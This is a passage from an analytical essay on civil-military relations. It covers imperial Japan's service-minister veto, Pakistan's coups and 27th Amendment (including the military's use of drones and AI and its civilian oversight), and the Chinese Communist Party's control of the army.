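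Weeks's scales also don't measure how much those insiders know about the forces they control, or whether a civilian ministry inspects the army's weapons, reviews its plans or decides in advance how units may use their weapons. In Germany before the First World War, for example, the army's plan for a war in the west required an attack through neutral Belgium. This made British entry likely, although German diplomacy aimed to keep Britain out. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow thought that if the chief of staff considered the attack necessary, diplomacy had to adjust to it. Downes blames the contradiction on the almost complete exclusion of civilians from military planning. Civilian insiders may therefore be able to dismiss a leader after a disaster without having had any say in the plan that caused it.

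The typology also does not cover force used inside a country, because militarized interstate disputes involve other states. In June 1962, Soviet troops fired on striking workers in the city of Novocherkassk and killed more than twenty people. The Soviet Union was a machine at the time, and members of the party's top committee had travelled to the city to deal with the strike. Insiders who fear the consequences of a foreign war may think that shooting unarmed strikers carries little risk, or less risk than holding back.

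Insiders can also lose their power over the leader, which removes the restraint on war. Dan Reiter, who introduced the roundtable, inferred from Weeks's coding of China after 1976 as a machine that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan, but this inference holds only as long as China remains a machine. A leader can turn a machine into a boss regime by taking over appointments and the security services, and the change may look like ordinary party discipline until it is complete. As deputy to President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Saddam Hussein spent years building up Iraq's security services before pushing al-Bakr aside in July 1979. A few days later he called a meeting of senior members of the ruling Baath Party, where an official read out the names of dozens of supposed traitors and guards led them from the hall one by one. Saddam then had surviving colleagues join the firing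 squads, and fourteen months later he invaded Iran.

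## Imperial Japan: service ministers who could bring down cabinets

Between 1912 and 1940, the Japanese army brought down two cabinets and stopped a third from forming, each time legally, by refusing to supply an army minister. Every cabinet needed an army minister and a navy minister (the "service ministers"), and for much of this period only the services could supply them. Some army officers also tried to seize power by force in those years, but failed.

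The Meiji Constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. He seldom gave orders of his own, so it mattered greatly who could advise him. Under the doctrine of the right of supreme command, the chiefs of staff, not the cabinet, advised him on military operations. The army had separated its general staff from its ministry in 1878, and the navy did the same in 1893. Both chiefs reported directly to the throne. The service ministers sat in the cabinet but could also go to the emperor on matters of command. Young (2024), in *The Breakdown in Democracy in 1930s Japan*, counts this direct tie between the services and the emperor, along with his sacred status, as the constitution's two most distinctive features. She argues that both later served to create a military dictatorship in all but name.

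The cabinet was much weaker than its European counterparts. *The Japanese Cabinet* (1936) points out that the constitution did not mention a cabinet, and that ministers shared the right to advise the emperor with elder statesmen, court officials, a Privy Council and the military chiefs. The elected lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, had no say in choosing ministers. The elder statesmen recommended a prime minister, and the emperor commanded him to form a government. Each minister answered to the emperor individually, so a prime minister could not dismiss a colleague who disagreed with him.

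The services still depended on civilians for money, because the cabinet drew up the budget and new spending needed the Diet's consent. Yoshino Sakuzō, a leading democratic thinker of the 1920s, called the arrangement "dual government". *The Soldier's Paths toward Public Administration in Modern Japan* (Shimizu, 2013) also cites Huntington's remark that the division worked in only one direction, since civilians had no authority in military affairs while officers could easily use their political influence to expand into civilian affairs.

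### The active-duty rule

The army ministry's 1886 ordinance did not specify who could be minister, although in practice the post always went to an officer. JACAR's *公文書に見る戦時と戦後*, an online exhibition by Japan's archive of Asian historical records, dates the active-duty rule to 19 May 1900. From then on, only serving generals and lieutenant generals could be army minister, and a matching rule applied to admirals and the navy. The prime minister was Yamagata Aritomo, a field marshal who distrusted political parties and had seen them form a cabinet two years earlier. He did not need the Diet's approval for the change, which his government made by attaching lists of eligible ranks to the two ministries' ordinances.

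The rule gave the army a veto that worked in five steps:

1. The army minister resigns, or a new prime minister asks for one.
2. The army's three chiefs (the outgoing minister, the chief of the general staff and the inspector-general of military training) meet to agree on a name.
3. They name nobody.
4. The prime minister cannot look elsewhere, because civilians and retired generals are ineligible. A serving general who accepts against the chiefs' wishes risks a transfer to the reserve, which makes him ineligible too.
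5. Without an army minister the cabinet cannot continue, and the prime minister resigns.

The lawful way around this was the emperor, who could command an officer to serve.

### The fall of the Saionji cabinet, 1912

In 1912 the army wanted two more divisions for Korea, which Japan had annexed two years before. Prime Minister Saionji Kinmochi was cutting spending because Japan was still paying for its war with Russia, and his cabinet rejected the request on 30 November. General Uehara Yūsaku, the army minister, submitted his resignation directly to the emperor on 2 December. The army offered no successor, and the cabinet resigned on 5 December.

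The elder statesmen chose Katsura Tarō, a general who had already been prime minister twice, to replace Saionji. The navy minister, Admiral Saitō Makoto, refused to stay in office, and according to *The Japanese Cabinet*, Saionji had encouraged him to leave. Katsura had to petition for an imperial edict commanding Saitō to keep his post.

The edict worked, so the services' veto could be overcome if the emperor was willing to act. But it badly hurt Katsura. Members of the Diet accused him of hiding behind the throne, crowds gathered outside the Diet in February 1913 and burned police boxes across Tokyo, and he resigned after about two months in office. Any later prime minister considering such an edict would have known what had happened to Katsura. The army did not get its two divisions until 1915.

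### The rule relaxed, 1913 to 1936

Admiral Yamamoto Gonbei, who followed Katsura, relied on the largest party in the Diet. On 13 June 1913 his government removed the active-duty requirement. Service ministers still had to be generals or admirals, but officers on the reserve and retired lists became eligible. The general staff objected, and Kigoshi Yasutsuna, the army minister who had agreed to the change, resigned later that month. The army also transferred some of the ministry's powers over organization and mobilization to the general staff, limiting what a minister it disliked could do with them.

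No prime minister ever used the new freedom. Every army and navy minister appointed between 1913 and 1936 was a serving officer.

The June 1913 change that made reserve admirals eligible to be navy minister did not end the veto either. In the spring of 1914 the emperor commanded Kiyoura Keigo, a former bureaucrat, to form a government. The navy wanted a promise of money for warships, Kiyoura refused, and the admiral he had approached declined to serve. Kiyoura gave up after about a week. Appointing a reserve admiral instead would have meant governing with a navy that rejected its own minister.

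For a time, party governments found serving officers who would work with them, including General Ugaki Kazushige, who as army minister abolished four divisions in 1925. In 1921 and again in 1929–30, a civilian prime minister looked after the navy ministry while its minister attended a disarmament conference abroad. The army made clear in 1921 that it would not accept this as a precedent for its own ministry.

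Reformers wanted to go further and open the posts to civilians. Andou's (1980) study of plans to attach officers to schools, *武官学校配属構想*, describes this as the main demand in a broader campaign for military reform. In March 1922 the lower house passed a resolution calling for shorter infantry service and a 40 million yen cut to the army's budget. Shimizu notes that the military made plans in case civilians became ministers. The posts were never opened to civilians, and by the end of the decade the parties had more urgent problems.

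### Manchuria, assassination and mutiny

The dispute over the right of supreme command became dangerous in 1930, when Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted limits on Japan's warships at the London naval conference over the objections of the chief of the naval general staff. Hamaguchi's opponents, among them the rival party in the Diet, accused him of infringing the emperor's right of command. Each side could find some support in the constitution, which dealt with command of the forces in one article and their size in another, and named only the emperor in both. Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified, but in November a nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August.

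On 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in Manchuria, blew up a stretch of Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers, and began to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo, formed by the party that had won the previous year's election, decided not to widen the conflict. Lieutenant General Hayashi Senjūrō then sent troops from Korea across the border without the required order from the emperor. After the troops had crossed, the cabinet agreed to pay for the operation and the emperor approved it. Within six months the army had set up a puppet state.

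In Feaver's terms, detection was certain and there was no punishment. Hayashi became army minister in 1934 and prime minister in 1937. Itagaki Seishirō, one of the officers who planned the explosion, became army minister in 1938. Other ambitious officers almost certainly noticed these promotions. The active-duty rule played no part, since it was not in force and no service minister had to resign.

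Violence at home left fewer people willing to stand up to the army. On 15 May 1932, young naval officers and army cadets shot Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in his official residence. The National Diet Library's *Crisis in Constitutional Politics* treats his death as the end of the prewar party cabinets. During the search for a successor, Nagata Tetsuzan, an influential staff officer, told the court official Kido Kōichi that if a party formed another government on its own, probably nobody would serve as army minister. Saionji, by now the last of the elder statesmen, recommended Admiral Saitō, whom an edict had kept in office in 1912.

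The emperor also gave way. In February 1933, Hirohito wanted to withdraw his approval for an offensive in Jehol, a province bordering Manchuria, because he feared it would damage Japan's position in the League of Nations. His chief aide-de-camp warned him that an order to stop the offensive might set off a coup, and it went ahead.

Three years later, on 26 February 1936, junior officers attempted a coup. They led about 1,500 soldiers into central Tokyo and killed Saitō along with the finance minister and the inspector-general of military training. Prime Minister Okada Keisuke survived because they shot his brother-in-law by mistake. Senior generals hesitated, and some sympathized with the mutineers. Hirohito insisted that the army put down the mutiny, which ended on the fourth day. Closed courts-martial sentenced the leading officers to death.

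The army's leaders nevertheless came out of the mutiny with more political power. In March, when Hirota Kōki was forming the next cabinet, his prospective army minister, Terauchi Hisaichi, objected to several proposed ministers as too liberal, and Hirota dropped them. The relaxed rule of 1913 still applied at the time.

Hirota's government restored the active-duty requirement on 18 May 1936. The army had asked for it, arguing that generals forced out after the mutiny might otherwise return as ministers. The argument was plausible, since these generals had a following among the rebellious officers. But the requirement also stopped a prime minister from choosing a retired general whom the army disliked.

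### Ugaki's failure to form a cabinet, 1937

The Hirota cabinet resigned on 23 January 1937. Terauchi had quarrelled with a Diet member who criticized the army, and had demanded that the government dissolve the house. Saionji recommended Ugaki as the next prime minister because he had good relations with the parties and seemed the general most able to restrain the others. According to the National Diet Library's *Stillbirth of the UGAKI Cabinet*, Ugaki received the emperor's command to form a cabinet early on 25 January. Colonel Ishiwara Kanji of the general staff, another planner of the Manchurian operation, organized opposition to him. Ishiwara's group cited Ugaki's suspected part in an abortive coup plot of March 1931 and his links to the parties and big business. Many officers had also not forgiven him for cutting the four divisions.

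The three chiefs decided to recommend nobody. Ugaki could not take the post himself because he was on the reserve list. He approached Koiso Kuniaki, the commander in Korea, who declined, reportedly because he expected the army to transfer him to the reserve before he could take office. Ugaki then asked the palace for an imperial message, which might have compelled a serving general to accept. Yuasa Kurahei, the emperor's closest political adviser, would not take the request to Hirohito because he feared bloodshed and did not want to draw the emperor into the quarrel.

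On 29 January Ugaki gave up, regretting in his letter to the throne that his task had been "obstructed by Your Majesty's Army". An aide told reporters that Ugaki thought the army might have violated the emperor's will, and censors banned the resulting article. Hayashi, the general who had crossed into Manchuria without orders, became prime minister on 2 February with the army's endorsement.

### The fall of the Yonai cabinet, 1940

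Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa became prime minister in January 1940 largely because Hirohito wanted him. As navy minister, Yonai had opposed the army's proposal for an alliance with Germany, which he thought would lead to a war that Japan could not win. After Germany defeated France in June, the army's planners wanted the alliance immediately. They also wanted to advance into Southeast Asia, which had oil and rubber and lay on the supply routes to China, where Japan had been at war since 1937. Yonai kept Japan neutral in the European war.

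The army made sure it had a replacement for Yonai before it acted. Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister who shared many of its aims, had resigned as head of the Privy Council on 24 June to make himself available. On 4 July, Prince Kan'in, the chief of the general staff, wrote to the army minister, Hata Shunroku, demanding his resignation. Hata was reluctant and first sent two subordinates to suggest that the whole cabinet step down, which would have spared the army the blame, but Yonai refused. On 16 July, Yonai asked Hata whether he meant to stay. Hata resigned, the army declined to name a successor, and the cabinet fell.

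The army had also chosen its next minister. The vice-minister and two officers below him had settled on Tōjō Hideki before Prince Kan'in wrote his letter. When Hirohito heard of this, he said he preferred General Nishio Toshizō. By custom, the incoming prime minister reported the new minister's name to the throne. Hata, after resigning, formally reported Tōjō's name himself before there was a new prime minister, which left the emperor no convenient way to insist on Nishio. Hirohito rebuked Hata but accepted the appointment. Konoe's government signed the alliance with Germany and Italy on 27 September.

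### How much the rule explains

In the traditional account, in 1936 the army regained the power to bring down cabinets or stop them from forming, and used it to dominate politics until the war. The National Diet Library gives a version of this account, in which the military "frequently" used the rule in these ways. The historian Tsutsui Kiyotada disputed the traditional account in a 2007 book on the army and politics after 1935. He argued that the rule's importance has been overstated, and that the outcome of each crisis depended more on how prime ministers and the emperor's advisers responded to the army.

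The record supports him in several respects. The word "frequently" is hard to defend, since after 1936 the army blocked one cabinet and brought down one other by refusing to name a minister. It also twice accepted an army minister it had not chosen during those years. In 1938 Konoe, in his first term, worked through the palace and Prince Kan'in to replace an army minister he found unhelpful. In August 1939 the army wanted Tada Hayao, but Hirohito insisted on Hata, and the army gave way. The services could also obstruct a government while the rule was relaxed, as the vetoes of 1914 and 1932 and Terauchi's objections in March 1936 show.

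An emperor and a willing service could get around the rule. In July 1944 Hirohito restored Yonai to the active list so that he could become navy minister again. Ugaki needed something similar in 1937 but failed because the palace would not confront the army for him.

But Ugaki's case is also the best evidence that the rule mattered. Under the 1913 version, he could have named himself army minister, as a general on the reserve list, and announced a complete cabinet. The army would then have had to choose between obeying him and openly defying a government that the emperor had commissioned. The restored rule made obstruction easier because the army could lawfully block him just by not supplying a minister. Even with a complete cabinet, Ugaki might not have been able to govern. He would have had no authority over the general staff's operations, and officers had killed two of the four prime ministers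 before him, Inukai in office and Saitō after leaving it.

The prime minister also could not dismiss ministers, which was nearly as important, and civilians exploited this too. In December 1931 the home minister, Adachi Kenzō, demanded a coalition government and would neither attend cabinet nor resign, so the whole cabinet had to resign. In July 1941 Konoe's entire cabinet resigned so that he could form a new one without his foreign minister. Any minister could bring down a government, but the army and navy could also keep the prime minister from re-forming it by refusing to supply a minister.

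The rule explains even less about how Japan's wars began and grew. Officers in the field started the conflict in Manchuria, and because the general staffs were independent, even a cabinet with a fully cooperative army minister had no say over operations. Assassination also intimidated the people the rule constrained. It is hard to imagine Yuasa refusing to help Ugaki without the killings of the previous year, when the mutineers' victims included the man who then held Yuasa's post.

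Officers also gained influence through routine administration. Under an ordinance of 1888, an officer who took a full-time civil job had to transfer to the reserve. Shimizu traces how later ordinances made exceptions. In 1927 the government opened some posts in a bureau for national resources to serving officers. In 1934 it put the army minister in charge of a new bureau for Manchurian affairs, and by 1937 it had a standard formula for keeping officers on active service while they worked as civil officials.

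Even so, the episodes of 1912, 1937 and 1940 show that a military can hold a veto over a government lawfully, without a coup. This can happen wherever a government needs something only officers can provide and nobody with the authority to overrule them is willing to do so. On Finer's scale, the threat to withhold a minister is blackmail, and Yonai's removal is displacement. Neither required troops to leave their barracks, though the 1936 revolt made the later threats easier to believe.

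### A junta without a seizure of power

Weeks classes Japan as a junta by 1937 because governments had come to depend on military officers for their survival. The fall of Yonai fits both that description and her view of what officers want well. The army removed Yonai, a prime minister who was himself an admiral, for being too cautious about an alliance that threatened to bring war with Britain and the United States.

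The classification is harder to apply to the decisions to use force. In Weeks's theory, a leader decides whether to fight, knowing that insiders may punish him for a defeat. In 1931, mostly colonels and majors made the decision, defied a government drawn from an elected party, and were rewarded with promotion. Even in 1940, relatively junior officials in the army ministry chose Tōjō, and their superiors went along. In the ISSF roundtable on Weeks's book, Downes used Japan to argue that she pays too little attention to how civil–military relations differ among dictatorships. The criticism has some force here, because one can know who is able to remove the prime minister without knowing whether the army's chiefs can restrain their subordinates.

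The audience was also not a single body. The army and navy disagreed about Germany for years, and each could withhold a minister. Tōjō, who became prime minister in October 1941, eventually lost office for failing in war, as the theory predicts. After American forces captured Saipan in July 1944, he tried to save his government by replacing some of its members. But former prime ministers and court officials, as well as admirals, helped bring him down, and a civilian minister, Kishi Nobusuke, wrecked the reshuffle by refusing to resign.

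### The civilian clause

Japan's present constitution, which took effect on 3 May 1947, requires the prime minister and all other ministers to be civilians. American occupation officials had written the first draft in February 1946, when Japan no longer had an army or navy. The Far Eastern Commission, through which the Allied powers supervised the occupation, insisted on adding the requirement because its members worried that a late amendment to the article renouncing war might allow Japan to rearm. Japanese had no settled word for "civilian" in this sense, so members of the upper house adopted a new one, *bunmin*.

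The constitution also removed the other conditions that had made the veto work. The Diet chooses the prime minister, who appoints ministers and may dismiss them at will. The emperor has no powers of government, so the military cannot bypass the cabinet by going to him. Japan created new armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, in 1954, and its governments have since interpreted the clause as excluding serving members but not former ones. In 2001 Nakatani Gen, a former army officer, became head of the defence agency. He held the post as an elected member of the Diet, and the prime minister could have dismissed him without asking the forces to agree on a successor.

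## Pakistan: elected governments and a dominant army

Article 243 of Pakistan's constitution provides that the federal government "shall have control and command of the armed forces". Dawn's *27th Amendment may be tabled next week* quoted this wording in late 2025, when ministers were preparing to amend the article. The army has nevertheless seized power three times, and no prime minister has completed a five-year term. Pakistani generals have used force, and between coups they have worked through judges, politicians and their hold on security policy. They never had the Japanese army's lawful power to bring down a cabinet by withholding a minister.

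### Three coups

In October 1958, President Iskander Mirza declared martial law and put the army's commander, General Ayub Khan, in charge of enforcing it. Ayub removed Mirza twenty days later. The new regime banned political parties, imprisoned politicians and took over the press (Andreopoulos, *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity*). In July 1977, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq deposed Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto after a disputed election, suspended the constitution and dissolved parliament. The state hanged Bhutto in 1979 for conspiracy to murder. In 2024 the Supreme Court found that he had not had a fair trial.

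The third coup shows most clearly that a prime minister's legal power to dismiss the army chief can be of little use if officers won't enforce it. On 12 October 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka. The officers Sharif needed to carry out the order sided with Musharraf. Soldiers occupied the state television station and surrounded Sharif's house, and the army controlled the country by the time Musharraf landed.

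Supreme Court judges accepted all three takeovers. In 1977 and 2000 they relied on the "doctrine of necessity", which holds that an otherwise unlawful act can be valid if the state's survival requires it.

### How prime ministers have left office since

Zia gave the president the power to dismiss elected governments, and after he died in 1988, presidents used it against Benazir Bhutto in 1990 and 1996 and against Sharif in 1993. Parliament finally abolished the power in 2010. Since the last period of military rule ended in 2008, the Supreme Court has removed two prime ministers. It disqualified Yousaf Raza Gilani in 2012 for contempt, because he would not ask Switzerland to reopen a corruption case against the president. It disqualified Sharif in 2017 for failing to declare income. The National Assembly removed a third prime minister, Imran Khan, by a vote of no confidence in April 2022.

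The army's role in these removals is hard to establish and probably differed from case to case. The team that investigated Sharif for the court included two officers from the military's intelligence agencies. Khan lost his majority after quarrelling with the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, over who should head the main intelligence agency, the ISI. A vote of no confidence is a normal parliamentary procedure, but the small parties that abandoned Khan had good reason to consider that the army no longer supported him. In his farewell speech in November 2022, Bajwa said that the army had interfered in politics unconstitutionally for seventy years, but that it had decided in February 2021 to stop, more than a year before Khan fell.

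The evidence about the army's dealings with political parties is firmer. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the army chief and the head of the ISI had illegally arranged payments to Benazir Bhutto's opponents before the 1990 election. Both men had been retired for about two decades when the court ruled. Before the 2024 election, courts convicted Khan in several cases, and the Supreme Court upheld a decision that took away his party's ballot symbol, so its candidates had to stand as independents. They still won more seats than any party, but Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, formed a coalition without them. Khan's supporters say officials falsified results, which the government denies.

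Elected governments have had the least control over policy on India, Afghanistan and nuclear weapons. In April 2017, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif issued an order dealing with a leak to the newspaper *Dawn*, which had reported a row between ministers and generals over militant groups. The army's spokesman announced on Twitter that the army rejected the order. The army withdrew the tweet eleven days later, but the public had already seen a general overrule the prime minister. On Finer's scale, the army's methods between coups have mostly been blackmail, and sometimes displacement.

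### The 27th Amendment

President Asif Ali Zardari signed the 27th Amendment on 13 November 2025, five days after the cabinet approved it. In the 336-seat lower house, 234 members voted for it, according to Ahmad and Asghar (2025) in *27th Constitution Amendment Bill sails through National Assembly with two-thirds majority*. The government had promoted the army chief, Asim Munir, to the five-star rank of field marshal in May, after a four-day conflict with India.

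Before the amendment, the army, navy and air force chiefs were formally equal, and a chairman of the joint chiefs coordinated them. The chairman's post was created in 1976 and reflected the experience of the 1971 war with India. In *Military overhaul* (Dawn, 2025), a retired general says the navy learned from the radio that the war had begun. The amendment abolished the chairman's post and created a Chief of Defence Forces. By law the army chief also holds this new post, so admirals and air marshals are not eligible for it.

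The text in the Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) sets these rules for appointment and removal:

| Position | Who appoints | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of Defence Forces | The president, on the prime minister's advice | No special procedure for an officer below five-star rank |
| Field marshal, or the navy or air force equivalent | The federal government, by promotion | Only by the procedure for impeaching a president |
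| Commander of the National Strategic Command (nuclear forces) | The prime minister, on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces, from the army only | No procedure in the amendment |

Under the amendment's text, the protection from removal belongs to the five-star rank, which only Munir holds. A four-star successor as Chief of Defence Forces would have neither this protection nor the immunity that comes with the rank. Many accounts attach the protection to the new post instead. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes a two-thirds majority as the requirement for removing the Chief of Defence Forces.

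Impeaching Munir would require two-thirds of the total membership of both houses sitting together, or 288 of 432 votes, whereas a prime minister can be removed by 169 votes in the National Assembly. The coalition that passed the amendment had 298 votes across the two houses, so in principle it could remove Munir, but it could lose no more than ten votes while acting against a man who has the army's support. It would also need grounds such as incapacity or gross misconduct, and a loss of confidence in his judgement would not be enough.

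The government described the protection more modestly. *Constitutional tweaks with far-reaching implications for military, judicial powers tabled in Senate* (Yasin, Samar and Anis, 2025) reports that Law Minister Azam Nazeer Tarar told the Senate that field marshal is a lifetime honorary title, distinct from the army chief's job, which has a five-year term. On this reading, only parliament can take away the title, and the command ends with the term. However, the clause as enacted forbids removal "from office", and another clause deals separately with what a field marshal does after his command ends. The natural reading is that a prime minister cannot dismiss Munir from his command before the term is over.

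Munir's term is also long. He became army chief in November 2022 for three years, and parliament extended the term to five years in 2024 (The Citizen, *From military rule to military power*). The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), a companion law to the amendment, then restarted the term from the date of his appointment to the combined post. He was appointed to that post in December 2025 for five years (Rickenstorf, 2026, *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan’s New Defence Laws*), so he will be in command during the general election due in 2029.

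The amendment bars criminal proceedings against a president for life and applies the same article to five-star officers, with whatever changes their position requires. A former president loses this immunity during any later period in public office, but it is unclear how that exception would apply to a field marshal. The amendment also bars courts from questioning a constitutional amendment on any ground. It moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president chose the new court's first chief justice on the prime minister's advice. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

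### Command of nuclear forces

The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on the use and development of nuclear weapons. Its other civilian members are the foreign, defence, finance and interior ministers. The amendment left this body in place, and Dawn judged that it "remains civilian-led and structurally intact".

In August 2026 parliament changed the membership of the National Command Authority. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) gave the Chief of Defence Forces the seat of the chairman, whose post had been abolished, removed the army chief's separate seat, and added one for the commander of the National Strategic Command. The authority still has five civilians and four officers, but two of the officers must now come from the army, and the commander is appointed on the Chief of Defence Forces' recommendation.

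Civilians lost more power over the appointment of the strategic commander than over nuclear launches, which a civilian-led committee still has the authority to order. The army controls who commands the forces that would carry out a launch, because the prime minister can reject a candidate but can appoint only someone the Chief of Defence Forces has recommended. The Army Act amendment also bars courts from reviewing the appointment. Shehbaz Sharif made the first appointment in July 2026, promoting Lieutenant General Aamer Raza, the army's chief of the general staff (The Express Tribune, *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC*, 2026).

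### The cases for and against

The government presented the amendment as a military reform. Its supporters told Dawn that it brought "clarity, not concentration". They argued that the post of chairman of the joint chiefs had become largely ceremonial, that the services duplicated one another's work, and that modern war required someone to combine them. Dawn was critical overall but conceded much of this. An analysis in South Asian Voices added that a single chain of command reduces the risk of accidental escalation and brings loosely supervised military programmes under control. When Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned about judicial independence and military accountability, the foreign ministry replied that only elected representatives have the right to amend the constitution, The News reported.

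Critics of the military argument thought it could have justified a different structure. In the United States, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and doesn't command the services. Pakistan instead gave the coordinating role to the head of its most powerful service. Abbas Khattak, a former air force chief, warned in the same *Dawn* analysis that a modern air force works badly as an auxiliary to another service.

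Critics objected on political grounds to the rushed process and to what the amendment gives one man. An opposition leader in the Senate complained that members had received the draft only moments before the law minister introduced it. Chatham House says the amendment formalizes the "hybrid" government of civilians and generals in place since 2018. It also reported speculation that the ruling parties had given up civilian control in return for their own security in office. The amendment also gave lifetime immunity to President Zardari, whose party backed it.

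The government's military arguments, based on the radio broadcast of 1971 and the demands of drone warfare, may justify a joint commander, but they do not justify giving him lifetime immunity or making him harder to remove than the prime minister. Immunity may make a general more willing to retire, because he need not fear prison. Musharraf's successors have had reason to fear prosecution since 2019, when a special court sentenced him to death for treason, although he was abroad and the sentence was never carried out. But an officer who knows that no court can try him also has less reason to obey the law while he is in command.

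An elected majority can follow every required procedure and still give away parliament's control of the army. Andreopoulos thinks Munir's position is more durable than his predecessors' because Munir has kept civilian institutions running and avoided the isolation that followed earlier coups.

### The Defence Forces Act of August 2026

On 20 August 2026, Zardari signed a law that set out the powers of the new post. The bill passed from the cabinet to his signature in a single day, according to Andreopoulos, and members of the National Assembly complained that they had not seen copies beforehand. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all three services, for which he answers to the federal government, and makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser. The Act overrides any conflicting law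 and takes effect retroactively from 13 November 2025.

The most important clause may be the one that now lets the chief retire or discharge almost anyone in the army, navy or air force, refuse a resignation, or keep an officer past retirement age. Only the navy and air force chiefs and the strategic commander are exempt. Pakistan's earlier military rulers depended more on their colleagues. Senior officers forced out General Yahya Khan, Ayub's successor, after the defeat of 1971. Generals whose careers depend on the chief will find it harder to force him out. In Weeks's terms, the change moves the army from collective rule by officers toward a personalist pattern, even though Munir does not head the government.

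### The armed forces' use of AI

The government also cited technology in its case for the 2026 Act. The statement of reasons attached to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) attributes the country's performance against India in May 2025 to "network centric warfare capabilities" and operations across several domains. In network-centric warfare, units share what their sensors detect, so that one can fire at a target another has found. Pakistani officials said their fighters had approached Indian aircraft with their radars off, using data sent from a surveillance plane. The statement does not mention AI, and sharing data this way does not require it, but software that recommends targets would depend on the same links.

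The air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in Islamabad in August 2020 for military and civilian research. The centre shows that the air force is investing in AI, but its announced aims are weak evidence of what pilots and commanders use.

In September 2015 Pakistan's army announced the first strike by the Burraq, an armed drone developed in Pakistan, against militants near the Afghan border. The armed forces have since added larger drones from China and Turkey. A person normally chooses the targets for these drones. A loitering munition, which circles an area and then dives into a target, can leave fewer decisions to its operator. The Israeli-made Harop, which India used in May 2025, can home in on a radar's emissions by itself, or an operator can direct the attack.

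Both countries used many drones during that conflict. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 of them toward 36 places on the night of 8 May, perhaps to test its air defences, and identified some of the wreckage as Turkish. Indian officials also reported shooting down Pakistani loitering munitions, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian Harops. Each government had reasons to exaggerate the attacks it had defeated, and no one can tell from the totals how many weapons on either side selected a target without a human decision.

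Pakistan has been one of the most persistent supporters of limits on autonomous weapons. In 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban, while American drones were carrying out strikes on its territory. In 2023 it proposed a treaty at the Geneva negotiations on these weapons. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the May fighting was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He called for a ban on military AI that operates without meaningful human control. This position also serves Pakistan's interests, because India has a much larger economy and would probably win an unrestricted arms race. The proposals may still be sincere, but a country can campaign for a treaty without applying its terms to its own forces in the meantime.

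### Who supervises the programmes

Formally, the service chiefs answer for the forces' AI to the Chief of Defence Forces, who answers to the prime minister and cabinet. Asif heads the defence ministry, both houses of parliament have defence committees, and the auditor general examines military accounts. The information technology ministry runs the national AI policy that the cabinet approved in July 2025, but the ministry is outside the chain of command.

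These arrangements identify the civilians who are entitled to ask questions, but not whether any of them reviews the air force centre's work, approves the degree of autonomy in a weapon, or sees test results before the forces use a system. The 2026 Act assigns none of these tasks to a civilian official, though the defence ministry may perform them under internal rules. The Act assigns the work of integrating the services' technology to the Chief of Defence Forces, who is also the prime minister's main source of military advice about it.

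A disputed attack inside Pakistan shows why independent access to the facts matters. On 19 May 2025, a drone killed four children in Mir Ali, near the Afghan border. Residents blamed the army and protested with the children's bodies, while the army blamed the Pakistani Taliban, who also fly armed drones. A minister trying to establish which account was true would need flight records and weapons logs, and the army would hold those for its own drones.

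## China: the ruling party's control of the army

Six officers sat with Xi Jinping on China's Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, when it took office in March 2023. By the end of August 2026, five of them had lost their seats, and the army had made no visible attempt to protect them. Xi, the general secretary of the Communist Party, was dismissing commanders almost at will while Pakistan's parliament was making its country's top commander harder to dismiss than the prime minister. Weeks classified China after Mao Zedong's death in 1976 as a machine, a dictatorship whose leader answers to civilian insiders. Xi's control of the army is fairly clear, but whether China is still a machine depends on whether any insiders can still remove him.

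### An army that belongs to the party

The Communist Party founded the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 1927, before it founded the People's Republic in 1949, and the army still serves the party rather than the state. The 1982 constitution created a state military commission, but its members are normally the same as those of the party's commission, so the two are in practice one body. The defence ministry mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and commands no troops. Dong Jun, who became defence minister in December 2023, did not get a seat on the commission.

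The commission's chairman can have more power than the party's nominal leader. In the spring of 1989 the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using troops against the protesters in Beijing. Deng Xiaoping, whose only remaining major office was commission chairman, ordered them in. Xu Qinxian, who commanded a powerful army formation near the capital, refused to lead it into the city, and a court-martial sentenced him to five years in prison. His troops went without him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

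Inside the army, the party works through a second set of officers, the political commissars. A brigade commander who wants to promote a subordinate or change a training plan takes the proposal to the brigade's party committee. The commissar, who has the same standing as the commander, usually leads the committee as its secretary, with the commander as deputy. Once the committee decides, the commander carries out the military side and the commissar handles political education, personnel and morale. In an emergency, the commander can act first and report to the committee afterwards. Smaller units have a simpler version, with a political instructor and a party branch in each company.

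The party's control of the army is a very thorough form of Huntington's subjective control, and it takes time away from preparing to fight. Timothy Heath, in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), estimated that units spend up to 40% of their training time on political topics.

Commissars are also serving officers, so the party relies on soldiers to monitor other soldiers. Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the commissar system from 2017, was one of the five men who lost their seats on the commission.

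### The chairman responsibility system

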